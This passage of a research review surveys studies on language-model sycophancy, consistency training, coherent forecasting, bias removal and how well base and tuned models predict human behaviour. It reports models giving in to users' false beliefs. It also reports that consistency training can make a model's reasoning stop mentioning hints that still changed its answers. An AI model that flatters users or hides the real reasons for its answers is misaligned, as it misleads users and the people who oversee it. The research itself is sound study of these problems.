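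Following a source to a wrong answer can be rational. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and spreads the rest evenly. A source then picks a different option. The source is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the model should now assign 65% to the source's option and 29% to its own. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available at the time, regardless of the true answer. They also found that models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

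In another experiment, the models were told either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, so the models don't seem to be agreeing in order to please a user who will see the answer. Training on approval could still have caused the behaviour, since a model can keep agreeing out of habit when the user won't see its answer.

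The most awkward result is that less sycophantic models can also be less responsive to credible sources. On a mixed set of questions, half of which the models had at first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A sycophancy test alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though it was much less willing to accept a good correction. Some of its reluctance may be reasonable, because a model that is surer of its first answer should change it less readily. But differences in confidence between models can't explain why prompts warning a single model against sycophancy also made it less responsive to credible sources. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87.

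In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues used examples of sycophancy to find 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported it, and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less, and their general abilities hardly changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights support flattery or excessive validation, so reducing factual sycophancy might not have prevented the GPT-4o episode.

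### Training models to ignore the hint

One remedy is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user hints at one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The first, which Chua and colleagues introduced, takes the model's answer to a plain question and trains the model to produce the same words when the question includes a user's wrong suggestion. The second matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its words. The table shows how often models avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

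| Model | Before | Matching words | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training the model on its own answers changed its accuracy on questions without a hint by at most 2.5 percentage points. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it gave in to users more often than before.

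Every hint in this test was wrong, so a model that always ignored users' hints would get a perfect score. By Bayes' rule, however, a model should give the same answer with and without a hint only if the hint carries no information. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. They saw little sign of this but did not test whether the models still accepted correct suggestions from users.

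The method also assumes that the model behaves well without the hint. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training that matched internal activity raised the rate of sycophancy by a further 18.8 percentage points on average. Training that matched words raised it by an average of 10 points, but the rate rose in some runs and fell in others, so the increase could be due to chance. The models' answers to plain prompts were often already sycophantic, so the training reinforced that behaviour.

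Ordinary tuning seemed to protect against this. Across a range of consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in sycophantic models built on base versions of Llama 3.1 and fell by 0.2 points in those built on the tuned versions. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to human feedback training. If they are right, this training, which people usually blame for sycophancy, can also make a model more resistant to it.

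Another side effect, which is harder to notice, is that a model's reasoning may reveal less about why its answer changed. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked at cases in which a hint still changed the model's answer after training. In those cases, models trained to match words mentioned the hint much less often than untrained models did. The model's answer to a plain question never mentions a hint, so training it to reproduce that answer also teaches it not to mention one.

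Their alternative bases the reward only on how often the model picks the hinted answer. Suppose it does so in 40% of attempts with the hint and 5% without it. The reward for each attempt is then −0.35 × (result − 0.40), where 0.35 is the gap between the two rates and the result is 1 if the model follows the hint and 0 if not. An attempt that follows the hint gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, regardless of what the model says about the hint.

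On types of hint absent from training, this method reduced hint-following in Llama 3.1 8B as much as matching words did. It also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, where matching words did not help on average. Neither model mentioned these unfamiliar hints significantly less often, although GPT-OSS did mention the type it had trained on less often. The method needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for matching words, but the model had to answer each one 256 times.

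## Trials of methods that make answers consistent

Training against sycophancy deals with one kind of inconsistency, in which a model changes its answer to match a user's hint. Researchers have also tried to make a model's probabilities consistent with one another, weaken its cognitive biases and give it stable preferences. The simplest methods change the prompt or average several answers. Others correct the answers afterwards or train the model.

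### Prompts and averaging

It is hard to predict which prompts will help. Andrews and Sarkar tried several on GPT-OSS-120B, with a stock's last 60 returns already in the prompt. Adding a count of how many returns fell into each range lowered the sure loss. Telling the model to count them itself, start from those proportions and then apply judgement raised it considerably. One likely reason is that each of the 14 questions was asked separately, so the model had 14 chances to miscount or to adjust differently. Naming the company also raised the sure loss, and adding a news headline as well led to a large increase.

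Warnings against bias reduce some biases and worsen others. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024, on questions from four existing benchmarks. The models picked the first option in survey questions 78% of the time, when chance would give 37%. An instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts greatly reduced this tendency. It also raised accuracy on questions about social stereotypes by 5.9%. But it lowered accuracy by 4.4% on anchoring and similar biases of judgement, where an answer counts as accurate if it matches the one the model gives when the question lacks the irrelevant feature. Knipper and colleagues had more success with detailed prompts, which in most cases improved resistance to bias by up to 14.9%.

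Averaging several answers reduces random variation but not persistent errors. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the results. The squared gap between the sum of the probabilities and 100% fell by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for sets of three or more alternatives. If the runs were independent and the gap were pure noise, averaging ten of them would cut it by 90%. So noise made up roughly 85% of the squared gap for an event and its opposite, but less than a quarter for the larger sets.

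### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

*Projection* replaces a finished set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set. For the startup forecast of 70% success and 15% failure, the nearest coherent pair is 77.5% and 22.5%. The table gives the squared error of each forecast before and after the correction.

| Outcome | Forecasts | Error on success | Error on failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
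| Startup succeeds | 70%, 15% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1125 |
| | 77.5%, 22.5% | 0.050625 | 0.050625 | 0.10125 |
| Startup fails | 70%, 15% | 0.49 | 0.7225 | 1.2125 |
| | 77.5%, 22.5% | 0.600625 | 0.600625 | 1.20125 |

The sum falls by 0.01125 whichever event happens. This is exactly the squared distance that the forecasts moved, 2 × 0.075².

A similar guarantee holds for any number of linked forecasts. Each possible outcome is itself a coherent set of probabilities, all of them 0 or 1, and the coherent sets form a convex shape. Draw a triangle between the original forecasts, their projection and the actual outcome. The angle at the projection is never less than 90 degrees, so

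(original to outcome)² ≥ (original to projection)² + (projection to outcome)².

The projection is therefore always closer to the outcome than the original was. Predd and colleagues published this result in 2009, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends it to corrections that enforce only some of the rules of probability.

The guarantee covers the sum of the errors, but a user may have asked only about success. If the startup fails, the error on the success forecast rises from 0.49 to about 0.60. On average, the correction improves this forecast only if the real chance of success is above 73.75%, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts. Projection divides the correction equally between the two answers because there is no information about which was worse.

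Yuan and colleagues give an example with nested events. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, but the second chance cannot be higher than the first. Projection moves both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast less accurate, since it was exactly right, but the total squared distance from the true chances still falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

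In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) apply the same geometry to a whole model that should answer equivalent questions identically. They prove that projecting the model onto the set of consistent models brings it closer to an ideal consistent model. The paper is theoretical, and the result depends on the measure of closeness. No single correction improves a model by every measure, except under very restrictive assumptions.

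### A second model that reads the reasoning

A forecaster's written reasoning may show which of two conflicting answers is weaker. Yuan and colleagues, at MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Labs, built a corrector that uses that reasoning.

For each forecasting question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions of three kinds: the opposite event, a full set of alternatives where possible, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The resulting clusters average about seven questions. GPT-5.1 then searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the whole cluster and answers yes or no to each question. The new forecast is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

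The researchers trained this smaller model to minimise

loss = 0.33 × accuracy term + 0.34 × distance term + 0.33 × consistency term.

The accuracy term is the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes are known. The distance term is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages needless corrections. The consistency term penalises broken rules. For example, the startup forecasts of 70% and 15% would get a penalty of (0.70 + 0.15 − 1)², or 0.0225.

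The test used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, all released after the training questions. The researchers barred GPT-5.1 from prediction-market sites so that it could not look up market prices. The corrector lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, averaged over three training runs. Violations fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for sets of alternatives and 83% for chains.

The table compares the corrector with other methods. Each figure is the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. The column for sums combines opposites and sets of alternatives.

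| Method | Brier score | Violations in sums | Violations in chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained corrector | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

*Platt scaling* adjusts each forecast separately. The version here multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. It is a weak comparison because the multiplier is normally fitted to past outcomes, whereas the researchers took this one from earlier work. The last row is a more informative comparison. When GPT-5.1 saw the whole cluster and the rules, but not the reasoning behind the original forecasts, it satisfied every rule but its forecasts became less accurate.

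The corrector was significantly more accurate than projection. It was also more accurate than the average of ten runs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). It was clearly more consistent than that average.

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Violations in sums | Violations in chains |
|---|---|---|---|
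| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No reasoning text | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Most of the accuracy gain disappeared without the reasoning text, but most of the consistency gain remained. Removing the consistency term increased violations but did not reduce accuracy. The related questions added little to accuracy, since ten sets of reasons about the same question worked almost as well. The method improves both accuracy and consistency, but these results give no sign that consistency itself made the forecasts more accurate. This agrees with Paleka and colleagues, who found that adjusting forecasts to satisfy one check did not reliably improve them.

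The gains carried over to later events, but the test questions came from the same kinds of source as the training questions and involved the same three relations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle other relations.

### Training on what happened

Training a forecaster only on outcomes might also make it more consistent, because true probabilities never contradict one another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They used about 52,000 open-ended questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

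Chandak and colleagues started from the reward that Damani and colleagues had used. If a model states its confidence honestly, an answer with chance p of being right gets an average reward of p². For a guess with a 10% chance, that is only 0.01, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They therefore added another point for a correct answer, which raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so stating it honestly still gives the highest average reward. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy improved.

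The researchers then tested the model with Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, using yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. A lower score means that a bettor could make a smaller guaranteed profit from inconsistencies in the model's answers.

| Check | Qwen3-8B | OpenForecaster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two events | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
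| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives an overall improvement of 44%, but its detailed table supports only 15%. A second measure of inconsistency fell by 4%.

Consistency on negation, the simplest rule, got worse. On this scale, 0.063 is about the score of a model that gives an event an 89% chance and its opposite a 1% chance. The reward scores each forecast separately, without comparing the forecasts for an event and its opposite. The training also included few yes-or-no questions, which may have left the model poorly prepared for these checks.

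Consistency also improved, though unevenly, on a kind of question that training had hardly covered. OpenForecaster's calibration improved more broadly, including on factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy argues that predicting text can itself produce inconsistency. Suppose half the people who wrote the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in slightly different styles. A perfect text predictor might then give the claim a 60% chance after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. A bettor trading at those odds could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for $0.40 and sell an identical one for $0.60, gaining $0.20 whether or not the claim is true. More text would not fix this, because the style is evidence about which group is writing, even though a user's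 choice of style is not evidence about the claim.

Dragonevskiy's remedy adds to the training loss the profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the model's inconsistent answers. In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this cut the profit from inconsistent answers on a claim and its negation roughly 100-fold. The improvement extended to a more complex logical pattern left out of training, which was more than his theory had predicted.

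However, half of the training runs ended with a model whose answers carried no information. A model can avoid losing to the bettor by giving every claim a 50% chance, so a penalty for incoherence must be paired with something that discourages this. Dragonevskiy added a term that rewards calibration, and the training then met all the criteria he had set in advance, with no loss of accuracy on the task. The calibration term alone reduced the negation profit by a factor of only about 2.4, so most of the reduction came from the bettor.

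The method worked less well on the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. That model looked almost perfectly coherent, but partly because it was close to maximally confident on most items. The training did nothing to stop the models from inventing facts.

Another approach trains a model to imitate consistent answers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested this on models whose verdict on a whole set of rules should match their verdicts on the separate rules. Imitation worked poorly on scenarios outside the training set, so the researchers switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency. Imitation does sometimes work in new settings, as when Bayesian teaching on flights also improved answers about shopping. The consistency reward uses the untrained model's verdicts on the separate rules as its reference, so the trained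 model could become consistent with wrong verdicts.

### Steering away from biases

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases by changing the models' internal activity. They recorded the activity after prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and after similar prompts that questioned it. The average difference between the two gives a direction v. While the model answers, the method subtracts a multiple of that direction from its activity h:

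h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased answers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B fell by 26% to 32%.

In control experiments, steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Steering may therefore weaken biases mainly by disturbing the model generally. Steering against biases of judgement also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 tests of ability by 19 percentage points, and Llama's by less than one point.

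In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) borrowed five techniques that psychologists use to reduce stereotyped thinking in people. They taught these to three models using examples in the prompt, instruction tuning and self-revision, in which the model revises its own answers. Self-revision, alone or after tuning, gave the best results. Bias fell by up to 14.8% on kinds of stereotype that the training had left out. The tests covered social stereotypes, so the results may not extend to anchoring or framing.

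### Training for chosen preferences

Consistent choices need a stable goal, which a developer can try to give the model. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one to maximise its own payoff and one to weigh that payoff against a moral rule. The original model almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma unless the other player had already defected, and it hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. Describing the desired preferences in the prompt didn't fix this.

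In this version of the game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. In one training example, both players get 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. The model is told to expect a 28% chance that cooperation is returned and an 11% chance that the other player cooperates after a defection. The average payoffs for the first mover are then:

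- 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 for cooperating;
- 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 for defecting.

A selfish player should cooperate when moving first. When moving second, it should always defect, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34.

The moral version maximises

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × expected payoff if everyone used the same strategy,

with κ = 0.5. If everyone cooperated first and then defected in reply, a player equally likely to move first or second would average (34 + 90)/2, or 62 points. If everyone returned cooperation, the average would be 81. That 19-point difference outweighs the 9 points that the second mover gives up, so the moral player returns cooperation.

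Each version learned from 400 examples of this one game, with the reasoning written out. The selfish version always defected as second mover, as a selfish player should. But it also cooperated every time it moved first, even when its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more on average. In one game, those beliefs implied an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting.

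The results were mixed on games that were not used in training. In a trust game, where keeping the money always pays more than returning it, the selfish version returned money 55% of the time, down from 95% for the original GPT-4o. In an ultimatum game, training to maximise payoffs made the model worse at maximising them. A player in this game can accept an unequal offer or reject it and leave both sides with very little. The selfish version accepted 56% of such offers, compared with 92% for the original model, and in the most unequal case it always turned down 15 points and took 10.

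When Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function to the choices, the moral version's κ was 0.41, reasonably close to the target of 0.5. The selfish version's κ should have been zero, but it rose from 0.05 before training to 0.17 afterwards.

Some effects reached beyond games. In a simulated market with two sellers, when prompts stressed competition, the selfish version set the price that economic theory predicts for competing sellers, while the original model charged slightly more. On standard safety tests, the training reduced social bias and made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, with little change in factual accuracy. But selfish play may not require special training, since the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini played these games much like payoff maximisers without it.

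### Penalties for breaking the axioms

Andrews proposes a more general method that does not require the developer to choose the preferences. A program would generate betting questions or shopping problems, collect the model's answers and calculate how far they are from the nearest consistent set of beliefs or tastes. Training would penalise that distance. For probabilities, the penalty would be the largest sure loss, which, by de Finetti's theorem, is zero only for coherent answers. For purchases, it would be 1 minus the CCEI, the efficiency index based on GARP. A third penalty would use his test of whether a model's choices match its beliefs.

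These penalties suit training because small changes in the answers generally produce small changes in the penalty, so a model can improve gradually. Andrews also proves that if prices are drawn at random from a continuous range, the CCEI cannot equal 1 when there is a violation. He suggests wording each problem in several ways, so that the penalty also covers answers that change only because the wording does. A second model could search for problems that the first answers inconsistently.

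Andrews's paper contains no training run. Dragonevskiy's experiments are the closest test of the penalty for probabilities, and they confirm that it needs support from other training signals. For purchases, the closest evidence Andrews cites is a 2026 study in which Aguiar and Kashaev trained a model of numerical time series, not a language model, on artificial data that satisfied GARP. The model became better at predicting consumers' choices. A language model could avoid the purchase penalty by always splitting its budget evenly. Andrews intends the penalties only to supplement other training.

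LawZero's plan to penalise inconsistent probabilities for hidden causes is also still a proposal. The strongest models in Potash's tests were already close to consistent without such training, but they made larger errors on problems with several linked claims, so a trial would need to concentrate on those.

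## Comparisons with records of human behaviour

A model's answers can be consistent without resembling people's. To measure the resemblance, researchers need records of what people did. Psychologists and economists have published many, often detailed enough to include every key press. A researcher can write out an experimental session as text, show a model the first part, and measure the probability it assigns to the participant's next response. This method suits base models because they only have to continue the text.

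### Scoring a prediction

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of compound words. The participant had to press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. This person pressed R for "descentmajor", "bunkpunk", "seaplane" and "westscheme", and E for "bloodshed". Only the answer for "seaplane" was wrong, since it is a word.

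A model's loss on a response is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the key the participant pressed, and a lower average loss means a better prediction. A model that always gives the correct key 95% loses 0.05 on each of the four correct answers and 3.00 on the error, "seaplane", for an average of 0.64. A model that gives the correct key only 80% loses 0.22 and 1.61, for an average of 0.50, so it predicts this person better. Knowledge of English doesn't count against a model in this test, as long as its probabilities allow for human slips.

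### Psych-201

The 2026 study used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in experiments on gambling, learning, memory, reasoning, language and economic games. Binz and colleagues compared base and tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families.

Tuned models predicted people's behaviour less well. The researchers measured the difference in each experiment by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the individual scores. The average d across experiments was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to handle images.

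These effects are small, since by a common convention even a d of 0.2 is small. If the losses followed bell curves, which is only roughly plausible, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model exceeds one from the base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if tuning had no effect. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The chat format doesn't explain the result, because the main results leave it out, as tuned models did worse with it.

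The gap has grown in successive generations of Qwen. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also became better at predicting people over these generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer tuned models predict people worse than older ones. The trend also comes from only one company's models.

On experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were less accurate as well as having a higher loss. Tuning must therefore have changed which options the models favour, though it may also have made them more certain. If it had only made them less random than people, their loss could have risen but their accuracy would have stayed the same. For example, suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while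 one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 0.93. Both models favour A, so they would be equally accurate if each named its favourite.

The largest losses were in reasoning and the psychology of language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

They also gave the models details about each participant, including age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which may predict the next one better than age does. Such details might still help when a model has no earlier responses.

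### Training a model to predict people

Further training can also make a model more human-like. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, collected in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. They trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the surrounding instructions. On participants held back from training, the resulting model, Centaur, had an average loss of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the base model and an average of 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models of the same tasks.

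An average loss of 0.58 means that the model typically assigned a probability of 56% to what the person did, and a loss of 0.44 means 64%. This improvement had a d of 0.20, which is a rough reference point for the smaller values for ordinary tuning. On experiments in Psych-201 that were new to Centaur, the improvement averaged 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Ordinary tuning therefore seems to reduce human-likeness because of what it rewards.

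Researchers dispute how Centaur makes its predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a person's earlier choices. Someone who has pressed the same key eight times will probably press it again, whatever the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025), Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of four tasks when given only the choices, and on all four when the instructions were replaced with an order to always answer J.

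The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The transcripts still showed participants pressing other keys, so a good predictor of human behaviour should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any of the altered versions.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models in the same way. They then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback participants received with generic wording, but kept the choices. This removed 75.7% of the models' gains from training and left them worse than chance, so they were not relying on earlier choices alone. All 14 beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar ones.

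Musslick (2025) points out that a model may predict a participant's next choice from the earlier ones and still behave implausibly when it has to produce a whole session by itself. Centaur produced plausible sessions in some tests. When choosing between two sources of reward, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. The comparisons of base and tuned models on Psych-201 measured only prediction.

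### Repeated games and single decisions

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested far more models on a narrower set of tasks. They compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. (This is a different team from the Shapira and colleagues who studied sycophancy.)

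In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with delay. In each of the 20 rounds of persuasion, a seller who knows a product's quality sends a message to a buyer. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The last group is two classic games, the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, each played ten times. The human players always played against language models, though they did not know this for certain.

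For each decision, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to "accept" or its equivalent. They correlated these probabilities with what people did, coded as 1 or 0, and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better match. They also tested single-round games and choices between two lotteries. Many people had faced the same problem in these tests, so the researchers correlated the model's probability with the share of people who chose each option.

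| Task | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Classic games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Single-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In repeated games, base models matched human behaviour better than their counterparts in 213 comparisons and worse in 22, and the margins were often large. In bargaining, among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with human behaviour was higher by a median of 0.36. When both models received the same plain text or the same chat format, the base model still did better in about five comparisons for every one in which it did worse.

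The ratio of nearly ten to one depends partly on which comparisons the researchers counted. They excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers, and pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3 with people's decisions. Without these filters, base models still had a clear lead, winning by 380 to 100, but the comparisons aren't independent, since 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models.

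The advantage appeared only after the first round.

| Game | First round, base to tuned | Later rounds, base to tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

Bargaining is the only game in which the tuned models' first-round lead is too large to attribute to chance. The reversal in later rounds is striking in all three games.

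### What tuning might change

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model's predictions away from what people do and towards what they ought to do. In a single-round game or a simple lottery, people often do roughly what they ought to. After several rounds, they bluff, hold grudges and punish unfair offers, and human raters may not reward a model for producing text that shows this behaviour.

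Their account of the mechanism starts from the formula for the ideal result of a common form of human feedback training:

tuned probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(reward of x ÷ β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its base version. If a base model gives retaliation 30% and forgiveness 70%, forgiveness earns 1 more point of reward, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4. Retaliation falls to 5.5%. A model that predicts people with these probabilities will badly underestimate how often they retaliate.

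As further evidence, the researchers compared people's choices and models' predictions in the single-round games with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.62 for people's choices, compared with an average of 0.41 for tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'.

This explanation combines two norms that can conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, whereas raters who like fairness would presumably prefer cooperation. A closer match to the equilibrium therefore doesn't show that raters' approval caused the shift. Reasoning skills or textbook game theory in the training data could also have produced it.

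Base models may also be better at using a long history. They are trained only to continue text, so they may more readily detect that a particular player rejects any offer below half. That would explain why their advantage begins in the second round, without any change in their judgements about how people ought to behave. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the use of history, the modelling of opponents or the novelty of long games.

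### Why the studies disagree about simple choices

Base models did better than tuned models in every area of Psych-201, including risky choices and economic games. Tuned models did better on the lotteries and single-round games in the study by Shapira and colleagues, although Psych-201 includes the same collection of single-round games.

Part of the explanation may be how they score predictions. Correlation rewards a model for ranking problems correctly, even if its probabilities are far too extreme. The loss on individual responses punishes extreme probabilities heavily. Consider four invented lottery problems:

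| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Correlation with people | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing the first lottery | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | | |
| Confident model | 1% | 10% | 90% | 99% | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| Cautious model | 45% | 35% | 65% | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The confident model wins on correlation, but its average loss is much worse than the 0.69 of a model that always answers 50%.

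The same divergence appears in real data. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked 2024 models, with and without written reasoning, to predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems.

| Model | Correlation without, then with reasoning | Mean squared error without, then with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.128, 0.197 |
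| Llama 3 70B | 0.53, 0.61 | 0.114, 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.137, 0.160 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.199, 0.164 |

For the first three models, reasoning improved the correlation but increased the error. The researchers averaged many answers per problem when these models didn't use reasoning, but took only one when they did, so every prediction made with reasoning was 0% or 100%. GPT-4o gave a single answer in both conditions, which probably explains why its error fell.

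The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, because tuned models were also less accurate than base models in Psych-201, and accuracy doesn't depend on how extreme a probability is. The prompts also differed. Psych-201 presents a choice between lotteries after the participant's earlier choices, while Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery by itself. Both results would make sense if base models are better at using the earlier choices. A direct test would score the same lotteries by both measures, with and without those choices.

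The effect of tuning also depends on how much people agree. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the prediction was no better than dividing the answers equally among the options. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it where they were most divided. For a question with two options, tuning lowered the score when the split was more even than roughly 76% to 24%.

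Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, but took away 1.7 points by making the models' answers less varied. These figures may favour tuned models, because tuned models stated a percentage for each option, whereas the researchers read base models' answers from their token probabilities. Still, the pattern suggests that tuned models do best on problems where most people prefer the same option.

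### Expecting people to be rational

In the gambling experiment, the models also predicted what people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned before predicting, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble worth more on average, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

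People similarly assume that others choose rationally, apart from some noise. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings closely matched those of a model that makes this assumption. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same task, and its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was 0.87.

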